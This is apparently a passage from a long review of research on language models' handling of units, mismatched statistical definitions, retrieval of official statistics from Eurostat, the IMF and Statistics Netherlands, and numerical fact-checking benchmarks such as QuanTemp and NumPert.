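In the experiments so far, the units were in the question. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, instead changed the unit partway through a solution. They gave 13 models the opening steps of a solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the models have to give the total in hours. The original solution reaches a total of 240 minutes, which the altered version gives as 14,400 seconds.

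Over 100 problems, average accuracy fell from 94.8% with the original steps to 86.2% with the altered ones. GPT 5.2 fell from 99% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 100% to 98%. The weakest model, Ministral 3B, fell from 83% to 50%, and GPT-4o-mini from 97% to 77%. Only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini were statistically significant, and GPT-4o-mini's only at a lenient threshold.

The true drops may be smaller. Many of the problems ask something like "How long will it take?" without naming a unit, so a correct answer in seconds can be marked wrong. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution for this reason.

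Some models noticed the change of units without a hint. In a problem that asked for minutes, the altered solution gave 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the inconsistency and went back to minutes, while GPT-4o-mini did not switch back and gave its final answer as 9,600 seconds. The accuracy scores can't show how often models noticed, since a model can convert back to minutes without mentioning the inconsistency.

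### When the unit is missing

Doctors often leave units out of their notes. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models the same patients' measurements in several formats. One task was to count the records that met a condition, such as a heart rate above a threshold. GPT-5 answered 79.6% of these questions correctly when the measurements appeared in a fixed sentence with full names and units, and 62.2% when they appeared in wording taken from real notes.

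To find the cause, the researchers altered the fixed sentence one feature at a time. Missing units and abbreviations such as "HR" for heart rate caused most of the errors, especially together. Changing the punctuation or order made almost no difference. Missing units can't explain GPT-5's whole drop, though, because the text based on real notes was also more than twice as long.

The measurements in this experiment were still clear without their units. A heart rate is in beats per minute even if the note omits the unit, and the correct count stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that units help a model match each number to the right measurement. Their experiment shows that models make more mistakes without units. It doesn't show whether a model would point out a missing unit that made the answer ambiguous.

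Units can also be wrong before a model starts comparing quantities. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that turns documents into text and tables, includes an error in which every number is right but the heading gives "USD thousands" for a chart in millions. A model that used this heading would get values a thousand times too small, even if it converted the units correctly.

### The same unit with different definitions

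Recent models seem to convert units well when the text states the units and the model writes out its working. Four of Atta-Duncan's five systems, all small or mid-sized, scored at least 97%. GPT 5.2 is the newest flagship model in these unit experiments. There seem to be no published unit comparisons for later flagships, but those models are unlikely to do worse than Qwen3.5-4B. Errors are still likely if a model answers quickly or mistakes one unit for another, as when code-writing agents confuse per cent with percentage points or an AI stock analysis mixes currencies.

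But better unit conversion would not help a system compare region A's 8% with region B's 15%. Both figures are in per cent, so the unit part of the margin is zero and the whole margin is log(8 ÷ 15) = −0.27. A system that converted units perfectly would still report that B has worse youth unemployment.

These experiments also never rewarded a model for declining to compare. Sasaki and colleagues used only units that convert into each other, and Atta-Duncan gave every problem an exact answer. Yuchi and colleagues mention 50 metres and 50 kilograms as an example of quantities that can't be compared, but left units out of their tests. A model could assume that any two numbers can be ranked and still get full marks in all of these experiments.

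## Retrieving official statistics: Eurostat and the IMF

Region A's 8% and region B's 15% have the same unit but different definitions. Statistical offices publish those definitions, so an obvious way to prevent mismatches is to give them to the model. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this greatly helps models pick the right series from a database, but they are much weaker evidence that a model would notice when two figures it already has follow different definitions.

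### Fetching figures from Eurostat

The best evidence comes from *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, September 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 on thirty questions about European statistics, on topics such as population, unemployment, prices and firms' use of AI. The model had to write a Python program to fetch each answer from Eurostat's public database. The answers included single figures, rankings of countries, and the gap between women's and men's unemployment.

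Such programs can easily go wrong without crashing. A Eurostat dataset often holds several measures for many groups of people, and the program has to select one using filters, which are short codes for the country, year, sex, age group and unit. A program that uses the total population instead of the labour force, which is the difference between A's ratio and B's rate, will still run normally and return a believable number.

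Necula tested the model under four conditions. In the simplest, it received only the question, the name of the dataset and the required output format. In the other three, it also received a *metadata card*, a short description of the dataset's dimensions, codes and units. Two of these three conditions allowed up to three attempts. In one, the model received an error message after a failed attempt. In the other, it received the original request again, with no indication that the attempt had failed.

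With extended reasoning switched off, the model answered every question three times under each condition, for a total of 360 runs, or 90 per condition. An answer counted as exactly correct only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, shape of the result, values and unit were all right.

| Condition | Programs that ran | Exactly correct | Silently wrong, among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
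| Question only | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Metadata card, one attempt | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Metadata card, retries with error messages | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Metadata card, retries without error messages | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The card reduced the number of runs that ended with the wrong filters from 39 of 90 to 4. The overall gain of 23 percentage points is less certain, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points, because there were only 30 different questions.

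It isn't clear how much of this gain came from definitions, because the card supplied Eurostat's codes as well as their meanings and the experiment can't separate their effects. A model may correctly describe the labour force as smaller than the population and still lack the code that selects it. Necula links the fall in wrong filters to supplying the missing codes, which seems right. Codes help a system query a database, but they would not help a chatbot compare two percentages from newspapers.

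Four of the benchmark's questions, which Necula classed as sensitive to concepts, are closer to our problem. The model got none of them exactly right in 12 runs without the card, but got 24 of 36 right across the three conditions with it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the card helped with more than easy lookups.

### What the retries added

The table seems to show that retries helped about as much as the card did. That is probably too generous to the retries. All three conditions with a card used the same prompt for the first attempt, so their first attempts should have done about equally well. They did not:

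| Condition with a metadata card | Correct on the first attempt | Corrected by a retry | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 46 | – | 46 of 90 |
| Retries with error messages | 55 | 14 | 69 of 90 |
| Retries without error messages | 59 | 10 | 69 of 90 |

Retries therefore account for only 14 and 10 of the 23 extra correct answers. The rest came from better first attempts, most likely by chance. Pooling the first attempts gives 160 correct out of 270, or 59%. On that estimate, the card raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the retries by about 13.

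Many of the failures that retries fixed had little to do with statistics. In the condition with a card and one attempt, the experiment's safety checker rejected 15 programs for importing a standard Python module it did not allow. A second attempt could easily avoid this error.

Error messages made no measurable difference. The interval runs from 12 points worse to 13 points better, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. The messages covered only crashes and badly formatted output, not the choice of a wrong age group or denominator. The model didn't get another attempt if its program returned a wrong number in the right format.

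This explains why about one answer in five was still silently wrong in the conditions with retries. Of these 39 silent errors, 15 were in the shape of the result, 13 in the unit, 6 in the values and 5 in the filters. A reader might well notice some of the wrong shapes, such as a single number where a ranking should be. The other 24 errors affected about one runnable answer in seven.

Reasoning might reduce these errors, since small models convert units much better when they write out their working. Necula tested one model with extended reasoning off, so the rates don't establish a limit on what current systems can do.

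### Correct answers in an unspecified format

Necula had run three of the conditions a day earlier with instructions that didn't specify which label to put on a country in a ranking, or whether to give a unit as a code or in words. Claude labelled Romania's entry "geo", but the scoring program accepted only "code". Claude also gave a unit as CP_MEUR, Eurostat's code for millions of euros at current prices, but the scoring program required the words "million euro".

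With these instructions, the condition with a card and error messages scored 53.3%. After Necula completed the instructions and reran the experiment, it scored 76.7%. When the original answers were rescored to accept any label in a ranking, they scored 74.4%, so nearly all of the difference came from formatting. The incomplete instructions had also changed a conclusion, because the benefit of retries with error messages was not statistically significant in the first run.

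The same problem occurred in Atta-Duncan's word problems, where the parser rejected 1.494 × 10⁴. It matters for mismatches because a table of scores may not distinguish a wrong unit from the right unit written in an unexpected way.

The completed instructions also told the model to report differences between percentages in percentage points. Few users would think to give this hint about a common mismatch, but judging by the rescored result, it cannot have helped much here.

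The scoring may also be too lenient about units. Necula's stricter rule, which requires a unit to include its denominator, is optional, so the main scores seem to accept "per cent" where the full unit is per cent of the labour force. Someone given A's 8% in that form would have the correct figure but not know what it was a percentage of.

### The IMF's test of ChatGPT

Most people who want a growth rate ask a chatbot for it and never see a program. In March 2026, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes economic data and forecasts for most countries, reported a test of this approach in *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026). General-purpose chatbots often gave figures that looked reasonable but were wrong.

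The economics blog Conversable Economist gives the prompt and the results for ChatGPT. The prompt was a request for a spreadsheet file with a table of economic growth rates from 2018 to 2025 for the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. The data were to come from the latest issue of the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main forecasting report.

| How the economists entered the prompt | Times | Accuracy |
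|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the report attached | 5 | 14% |

These percentages are presumably shares of correct individual figures rather than of fully correct tables, because shares of ten tables can only be multiples of 10%. Each table should contain 56 figures (seven countries over eight years).

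Surprisingly, attaching the report did not help. Five prompts in a single conversation are too few to show that attaching it made the answers worse, since a mistake in the first table can carry over into the next four. But the result shows that a chatbot can produce the wrong numbers even when it has the right document.

The test is also old. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025), by the IMF's chief statistician, described what seems to be the same test in December 2025, a year and several model generations ago. Current chatbots are probably much better at copying a table from a document. Kroese adds that most of the wrong figures were close to the right ones, which makes the errors harder to detect.

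### Wrong numbers and misplaced numbers

A figure that is close but incorrect may be made up, or it may be a real statistic from an earlier edition or a different series. The accuracy scores do not distinguish between these cases, although only the second is a mismatch.

*Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (Market Research Society, 2025) reports a smaller test. In June 2025, two data scientists asked chatbots and search tools for the quarterly changes in the UK's GDP in 1973, and treated the then-current figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) as correct.

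| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Google's search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 13.2% or 3.7% |

Multiplying the four official quarterly changes gives 1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 = 1.037, so the economy grew by 3.7% over the whole year. This matches one of Google's two figures for the fourth quarter. The search summary may have found correct figures for growth over twelve months and presented them as changes over three. One matching number could be a coincidence, but this would be a typical mismatch in the reference period.

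ChatGPT's answer may have a similar explanation. The Market Research Society report notes that two ONS pages give different figures for what appears to be the same measure, apparently because the ONS revised the first two quarters between 2018 and 2025. ChatGPT's figures differed from the current ones only in those two quarters, so it may have found the older version, which was correct when the ONS published it.

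If these explanations are right, a model that copied every number perfectly would still have made both errors. To avoid them, it also had to identify which series, and which version of that series, the numbers came from.

### From a question to a database query

The IMF's solution is a system called StatGPT. The language model in it doesn't produce the statistic from memory or search the web for it. It writes a query for an official database, in roughly these steps:

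1. The user asks a question in ordinary language.
2. The model translates the question into a query that follows the SDMX standard, specifying things like the dataset, country, indicator and period.
3. The system sends the query to the organisation that publishes the data.
4. The organisation's database returns the figures in a standard format.
5. A model uses these figures to answer the user.

According to the IMF's summary of the paper by Tebrake and colleagues, this gives users the exact published figures "every time". The claim is plausible for any query that selects the intended series, because the number then comes straight from the database. Tebrake writes in the May 2025 slides *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* that the advantage is that "you are generating a query that you control".

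But a query that selects the wrong series still returns that series' exact figure. The slides show how easily this could happen. For a request about growth and inflation in the G7, Tebrake lists 20 possible sources and 11 possible series, including gross domestic product, gross domestic income and two versions of the US consumer price index.

Another slide concerns government debt, which a chatbot had given as 117.1, presumably as a percentage of GDP. The October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* gave 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts some of what the government owns from what it owes. A database query would have avoided the incorrect figure, but the user would still have had to work out which of the two correct ones to use, and they differ by almost 26 points. A ranking that used gross debt for one country and net debt for another could be badly misleading even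 if every figure in it were exact and official.

Growth has the same problem. Suppose one country's GDP grows by 2% and its population by 1.5%, while another's GDP grows by 1% and its population stays the same. The first economy grows faster in total, but the second grows faster per head, at 1% against about 0.5%. Someone who asks which country's economy is "doing better" might want either answer.

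The same office can also publish two versions of a statistic, as INSEE does with its two consumer price indices. A query for French inflation can return either, but only the one that follows Eurostat's rules is suitable for comparison with Germany's Eurostat index.

In *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a Data Stewards commentary on the IMF paper, Verhulst and Zable argue that when metadata are incomplete, a system may take "inflation" to mean whichever indicator is easiest to find. No check on the number itself would catch this error, because the number is real.

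StatGPT has components that could help, including one that looks up which datasets are available and one for general knowledge. The IMF has also built a separate chatbot for definitions and accounting rules, which Tebrake (2025) presented in the same month in *Statistical Standards Chat (StatSChat)*. It could explain gross and net debt, but users who don't know that there are two kinds of debt figure are unlikely to ask.

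### The Statistics Netherlands benchmark

*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, November 2026) deals more directly with the choice of series. It contains 2,559 questions in English and Dutch about 2,241 tables from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical office. A model has to answer each question by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Four experts from the office checked every question and answer.

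The tables come with a *metadata graph*, a network that links each table to its measures and categories and records their labels, definitions and units. Lageweg and colleagues explain why column names alone aren't enough. "Green energy" includes biomass in one table and excludes it in another. Two municipalities may merge, and the same name then covers a larger area the next year. In 2023, the office changed how it calculates electricity prices in its consumer price index. The first two examples are differences in boundary, and the third is a break in a series.

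The benchmark also uses the graph to reject some calculations. A query may not aggregate measures with different units or no physical dimension, which rules out adding a weight to a sum of money or adding two different percentages. The rule presumably applies only to combinations of different measures, because the paper's worked example averages a measure with no physical dimension, the number of pupils at small Catholic primary schools, over two years.

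This is one of the few automatic safeguards against combining incompatible figures, but it checks only units, not definitions. It would reject a query that added A's 8% to B's 15%, but it would also reject one that added two properly matched rates, because it doesn't distinguish rates from ratios. It would allow a query that added two green energy figures in the same unit, even if only one included biomass.

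The researchers tested four models on two tasks. In one, the prompt contained the right tables. In the other, which they call end-to-end, a search program first had to find them among more than a thousand tables. The *observation score* below measures how well a query selected the right measures and categories, and the *number score* measures how well the returned numbers matched the expected ones. A perfect score on either is 1.

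| Model, English questions | Observation score, right tables given | Observation score, end-to-end | Number score, right tables given | Number score, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The drop shows how much harder the questions become when a system has to find the tables itself. The search program placed all the necessary tables among its top five results for only 65% of the English questions, and the models saw only those five. The prompts included metadata in both tasks, and the researchers didn't test the models without it, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of metadata.

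The scores also do not show how well models use definitions. The graph contains definitions, but the researchers' description of the prompts mentions only labels, units and hierarchies for each measure and category. A model given only the label "green energy" could not determine whether the category included biomass.

By the strictest measures, no more than 16% of answers matched the expected output completely, even with the right tables. Much of this shortfall is another formatting problem. When asked how much electricity went to the culture, sports and recreation sector in Amstelveen in 2010, GPT-6 returns the amount, but the expected output also has columns for the region, year and sector. In 17% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and language, a query selected exactly the right data and returned the right values but still scored zero because of mismatches like this.

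The models' mistakes in choosing categories are more worrying, because a query with the wrong category can still run and return the correct figure for the wrong group. With the right English tables in the prompt, 18% to 23% of queries lacked a category they needed, in most cases because the model had chosen a wrong one. For 45 of 307 English questions, all four models chose wrong categories, so using several models to check each other would not reliably catch these errors.

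Questions that combine two tables come closest to a comparison between sources. Their average observation score fell from 0.82 with the right tables to 0.41 end-to-end, and only 27% of the end-to-end queries that ran used the right tables. A system that can't find the right two tables won't get as far as checking their definitions.

### How the tests avoid mismatches

These tests measure whether a model can choose or retrieve a series, but not whether it warns a user that two sources define a statistic differently.

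Their designers had good reason to avoid mismatches, because automatic scoring is much easier when each question has one correct answer. Necula named the dataset in every question, and the IMF's economists named the report. Lageweg and colleagues left out questions that ask for calculations across incompatible units and questions about measures that look identical but whose methods changed over time. They recommend adding both, because real users will ask them.

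*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, November 2026), which tests how well models remember official statistics, takes the same approach. Its extension to all 54 African countries uses a single source for each indicator because different surveys "genuinely disagree". This makes the scores fair, but it removes the disagreement that a careful reader would need to notice.

A high retrieval score therefore doesn't show that a model will detect mismatched definitions. If a benchmark asked for region A's ratio in one question and region B's rate in another, a model that answered 8% and 15% would get full marks, even if it would rank the two regions by those figures without noticing the mismatch.

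Failing a retrieval test is stronger evidence about a system's ability to compare statistics than passing one. A model that confuses the labour force with the population when it queries a database has probably already produced a mismatch, and it is unlikely to notice one later. Retrieval tests are therefore useful for ruling out systems, but passing them doesn't show that a system can be trusted with comparisons.

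### Better metadata or better judgement

Statistical organisations mostly see metadata as the remedy. In a paper for the UN Statistical Commission, the World Bank points out that open data licences let other organisations republish official figures without detailed metadata. This can lead to mislabelling, as on the Trading Economics page that shows Eurostat's ratio under the name of the rate. The World Bank wants statistical offices to publish machine-readable definitions and distribute them with the data through SDMX and similar channels.

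The organisations behind SDMX agreed on a similar commitment at a 2025 conference. They want to build a Global Trusted Data Commons, a shared collection of official statistics that AI systems could use directly. Kroese also calls for well-structured metadata, and the programme described in World Bank's *AI for Data* uses AI to improve metadata. Such work could prevent some of the loss of footnotes that the OECD complains about, as long as chatbots pass on what they receive.

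There are good reasons for this view. No model, however intelligent, can tell from "8%" alone whether the denominator is the labour force or the population. The Eurostat experiment also suggests that metadata can be cheap to use. All 360 runs cost about $6.48 in model fees, although this excludes the work of preparing the cards.

A model's memory of statistics is a poor substitute for metadata. A model that already knew a country's unemployment rate might notice that a ratio under the same name looked too low. But Afolabi and colleagues found that even the three strongest of their eight models, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, correctly answered only 66% to 79% of English questions about British and American statistics. No model scored above 31% on Nigerian statistics in any language. What models remember would therefore protect readers in poorer countries the least.

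The opposing view is that models need judgement because metadata will often be missing. Many of the figures people compare come from news articles, company reports and academic papers, and no international standard will make all of these include a machine-readable definition. When the definition is missing, the model has to detect that without help.

Even with complete metadata, a model still has to check whether A's figure is a ratio and B's is a rate, decide whether the difference matters for the question, and tell the user. Necula proposes a separate program that would check each answer's dataset, codes, unit and calculation against a written specification. When this check isn't possible, the system would decline to answer or refer the question to a person. That would work well for a statistical office that produces the same table every month. But a user who asks where youth unemployment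 is worse has not written a specification, and the hard part of writing one is choosing between the rate and the ratio.

Statistical offices should probably improve their metadata first, because they control it and every system that uses their data would benefit. But more metadata will not fix a model that ignores the metadata it has, and it is not yet clear how common that is. To find out, researchers could give a model A's 8% and B's 15% with both definitions, ask which region is worse off, and then repeat the question without the definitions. Published metadata could supply many such pairs. A model that overlooked the different denominators even with the definitions would need better judgement. If it caught the difference with the definitions but compared the figures anyway without them, better metadata would help, but the model would still need to learn to ask for missing denominators.

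## Fact-checking numerical claims

Incompatible definitions should be easier to catch in fact-checking than in ordinary questions, because a fact-checking system's task is to decide whether a claim is true. A user who asks a chatbot which region has worse youth unemployment gives it no particular reason to check the figures. A model that misses incompatible definitions when fact-checking will therefore probably miss them in ordinary questions too.

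The main tests of automated fact-checking can't show how often systems detect incompatible definitions, because they score only the verdict, not the reason for it. A system can reject a comparison without detecting that its definitions are incompatible.

### An average over the wrong households

*QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) introduces its collection of fact-checked numerical claims with one about American taxes, in which professional fact-checkers caught a changed denominator. The claim, labelled False, was that US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. According to the evidence, $794 was the average increase for only the 8 million households earning up to $86,100 that would pay more, about 6.5% of the nearly 122 million households in that income group.

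The $794 is an accurate average over the households that would pay more. The claim presents it as an average over all families at that income, which makes a large difference:

total increase = 8 million × $794 = $6.35 billion

$6.35 billion ÷ 122 million households = $52

Even $52 is an upper limit, because the other 114 million households would see either no change or a tax cut. The original figure also covers households earning up to $86,100, while the claim applies it only to families making about that much.

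To catch this, a model needs more than a source for the $794:

| Evidence the model has | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| Households earning up to $86,100 face an average increase of $794 | The claim looks true |
| The average covers only the 8 million households that would pay more | The claim may be misleading, depending on how many households would not |
| The income group contains 122 million households | The claim is false, because most of the group would not pay more |
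| The average tax change for all families making about $86,000 | The figure that the claim should have given |

The available evidence stops at the third row. A model can therefore reject the claim but can't correct it.

Finding the second and third rows is also a search problem, because the claim doesn't include the number of households affected. V and colleagues point out that searching for a claim's own words returns a narrow set of pages, often about claims that have already been checked. So they had language models break each claim into questions and searched for those as well. For the tax claim, the important question is how many households would pay more.

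### Where the claims and labels come from

QuanTemp contains 15,514 claims that 45 fact-checking organisations had checked. The American sites PolitiFact and Snopes supplied the most. The researchers started with about 140,000 fact-checks in English and kept the claims that contained quantities or dates. They then collected 423,320 snippets of evidence from the web, leaving out more than 150 fact-checking sites so that a system couldn't copy the published verdict.

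Fact-checkers use many different ratings, which the researchers reduced to three labels. About 58% of the claims are False, 23% are Conflicting and 19% are True. A system that always answers False would therefore be right more than half the time.

The collection includes comparisons as well as single statistics, intervals and dates, but a comparison doesn't necessarily involve incompatible definitions. A claim that one country has twice as many people as another compares the same statistic for both, and if it is false, one of the numbers is wrong. A system could therefore score perfectly on comparisons by checking each number separately.

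CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking systems, used QuanTemp for its English task on numerical claims in 2025 and 2026. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the definitions competitors used. True means the evidence fully supports the claim, False means the evidence clearly refutes it, and Conflicting means the evidence is ambiguous, partly supportive or contradictory.

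These definitions do not clearly cover claims that compare mismatched statistics. Suppose a politician says that youth unemployment is nearly twice as high in region B as in region A, at 15% against 8%. Both figures are accurate, so a system that finds them will probably answer True. A human fact-checker who noticed that one is a rate and the other a ratio might rate the claim false, half true or misleading, and the last two ratings would probably become Conflicting.

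More labels don't solve the problem. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, acknowledge that simple labels don't capture well claims that are technically accurate but misleading. They used five labels for their 61,514 claims, but the middle one, "Partly False/Misleading", covers both a claim with one wrong number and a claim with two correct numbers that shouldn't be compared.

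### What a correct verdict shows

A system that correctly answers Conflicting may have found that two figures have different definitions, that half the claim was wrong, or that two sources disagreed. It may also have been uncertain. Anik and colleagues' program converted model answers such as "partially true" to Conflicting.

A fact-checking model may not use the evidence it is given. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict the labels of numerical claims under three conditions: the claim alone, the claim with evidence from the web, and the claim with the fact-checkers' own article.

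The table compares its results with those of two teams that entered CheckThat!. The *F1 score* for a label combines the share of claims with that label that a system finds and how often it is right when it uses the label. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels. Both run from 0 to 100 here.

| System | F1 for Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, claim only | 47.4 | 50.7 |
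| RoBERTa, claim and web evidence | 49.7 | 59.1 |
| RoBERTa, claim and fact-checkers' article | 48.8 | 62.9 |
| CheckThat! 2025, Anik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 42.4 |
| CheckThat! 2026, Sinha and Shrestha, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.7 | 59.0 |
| CheckThat! 2026, Sinha and Shrestha, word-frequency model | 18.0 | 58.8 |

RoBERTa's score for Conflicting barely changed when it received evidence. Someone who sees only the claim about tax can't know that the $794 is an average over 8 million households, so RoBERTa must have learned what kinds of wording tend to get a mixed rating. This worked nearly as well as reading the article that explained the fault. Evidence helped with the other labels, which is why macro-F1 rose.

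The competition results come from Anik and colleagues and from Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*. They are individual entries, so other competitors may have done better, and the test claims changed between the two years. Anik and colleagues' system also shows how badly a good result can travel. They reported a macro-F1 of 94.5 on claims they had held back from training, compared with 42.4 on the official test. (The three label scores behind the 94.5 average only 88.4, but the fall is enormous either way.)

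All the models in the table are small or old. Current flagship models would probably choose the right label more often, but the labels would be no more informative. A flagship model could label the tax claim False because the published fact-check was in its training data, and it would score the same as one that compared the denominators.

### The written reasoning added in 2026

In 2026 the organisers of CheckThat! changed the task to include reasoning. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, describe how it works:

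1. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, writes 20 *reasoning traces* for each claim. Each trace is an argument that ends in a verdict.
2. A competitor's system ranks the traces from most to least useful.
3. The system gives a final verdict based on the traces it ranked highest.
4. The organisers score both the ranking and the verdict.

This could have shown whether systems recognise a mismatch, because a trace can include the fact that the $794 covers only 8 million households. But the organisers count a trace as relevant if it leads to the correct verdict. A trace that rejects the tax claim on the false ground that "the plan cuts everyone's taxes" counts as much as one that identifies the changed denominator. If all 20 traces for a claim reach the right verdict, every ranking of them gets the same score.

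Sinha and Shrestha's entry shows that the reasoning in a trace can matter little. By their description, one of their two systems received the claim and each trace's verdict, but not the argument. It did slightly better overall than the other, which used the full text of the trace and counted the numbers that the claim, evidence and trace had in common. Counting shared numbers can expose a wrong figure, but it doesn't help with the tax claim, where $794 appears in both the claim and the evidence.

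They also tried splitting each claim into at most two simpler ones, but this lowered macro-F1 from 59.0 to 55.8, which they attribute to noise from the splitting. Splitting can also hide mismatched definitions, because "A's youth unemployment is 8%" and "B's youth unemployment is 15%" can each pass a check when the comparison between them should fail. Splitting a claim helps a system search for evidence, but the system then has to recombine the parts before it reaches a verdict.

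The organisers could fix the scoring without a new dataset. Fact-checkers publish their reasons, so annotators could mark which traces give the same reason as the published article. A competitor would then get credit for finding the changed denominator, not just for answering False.

### Changing the numbers in true claims

Another kind of experiment controls more closely what is wrong with a claim. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in true claims from QuanTemp and checked whether models changed their verdict from True to False. They supplied the correct evidence each time and left out claims labelled Conflicting. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and used training to try to fix models' failure to catch altered numbers.

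The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. GPT-5 comes from the 2025 experiment and the other models from 2026.

| Change to a true claim | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training on altered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (correct verdict: True) | 76 | 78 | 86 | 93 |
| Wrong approximate number, such as "about 5 years" for 50 | 94 | 93 | 85 | 96 |
| Wrong number in words | 86 | 86 | 70 | 96 |
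| Range that excludes the right number | 92 | 93 | 82 | 96 |
| Random number of the same length | 89 | 90 | 87 | 100 |
| Negative number, such as −5% for 5% | 33 | 39 | 27 | 98 |
| Number hidden behind # signs | 20 | 17 | 9 | 100 |

The large drops in accuracy are in the last two rows. The 2025 paper's summary reports drops of up to 62% for leading commercial systems, but its results include larger ones. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87% on unchanged claims to 14% on claims with hidden numbers.

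These may not be failures of fact-checking. "Unemployment fell to ####" is incomplete, and a model that can answer only True or False cannot mark it as incomplete. Aarnes and Setty examined the reasoning of two models. The models often treated the # signs as a gap and filled it from the evidence, and often dismissed a minus sign as a typing error, but a human editor might well do the same.

Filling the gap is still a worry when comparing statistics, because a model that fills in a missing number from the evidence may also fill in a missing denominator and assume that region A's 8% is the same kind of percentage as the other source's. The experiment doesn't test this, but it shows that models often fill in an incomplete claim without pointing out what was missing.

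GPT-5.4 Pro was right about plainly wrong numbers 86% to 93% of the time. Some of that success probably reflects a general tendency to answer False, since it also rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims.

### Prompts, training and false alarms

Aarnes and Setty first tried prompting the models with one altered claim of each kind and an explanation of why each was false. The gains in accuracy varied a lot. Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning improved from 16% to 68% on hidden numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning improved from 59% to 88% on negative numbers, but only from 17% to 26% on hidden ones.

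The prompt also caused false alarms. Gemini's accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 72% to 63%. When the researchers replaced a correct number with a range that contained it, Qwen3-32B without reasoning accepted 44% of the claims, down from 62%. Games that teach people to spot fake news had the same side effect.

Aarnes and Setty got better results by training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of original and altered claims. Its average accuracy on altered true claims rose from 63% to 98%, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored 74% without this training. Qwen3-8B hadn't simply learned to reject everything, because it also accepted 91% of true claims whose numbers had been rewritten without becoming wrong, up from 85%.

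Accuracy depended heavily on the training examples. When the researchers trained the same model only on unaltered claims, it correctly classified 96% of the true ones but caught only 9% of the altered versions. It had apparently learned what true claims look like instead of checking the numbers. A model trained on every kind of alteration except hidden numbers caught only 13% of that kind.

The skill also did not carry over when the evidence changed instead of the claim. The researchers tested this with pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual revision, where the new number made a claim true or false. The trained model judged both versions correctly in 54% of pairs, compared with 84% for the untrained model. A typical mistake was to accept "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of "more than $25 million". The model seemed to check whether two numbers were close and ignore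 the comparison stated in the claim. Training on changes to both claims and evidence brought accuracy above 98% on both tests.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train models to catch mismatches, but it also suggests that the models would need examples of each kind, since training on changed denominators might not help them catch changed boundaries. In both experiments, the error was always in the number, unlike in tests that insert many kinds of errors into long documents. None of the six alterations keeps the number but changes its definition, such as by turning "8% of young people in region A are unemployed" into "8% of the youth labour force in region A is unemployed". The number would still match the source, but the claim would be false because the correct figure for the labour force is 20%. Aarnes and Setty also say that their results may not extend to unit conversions or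 to numbers in tables, where many published statistics appear.

### Remembering that sources disagree

A model could also catch a mismatch by recalling that more than one figure has been published. If it recalls both 6% and 24% for youth unemployment in Romania, the difference is a reason to check what each figure measures.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory with ElephantBench, a benchmark published in August 2026 that contains 1,094 questions on which sources give different answers. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would exclude from training data and used a language model to find pairs that disagreed about the same fact. A second model turned the disagreements into questions, and a third looked for independent support for each answer before people reviewed the results.

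The 32 models tested had to answer without documents or search. An answer counted as *complete* if it gave every verified account and no wrong one, and as *partial* if it gave some of them.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
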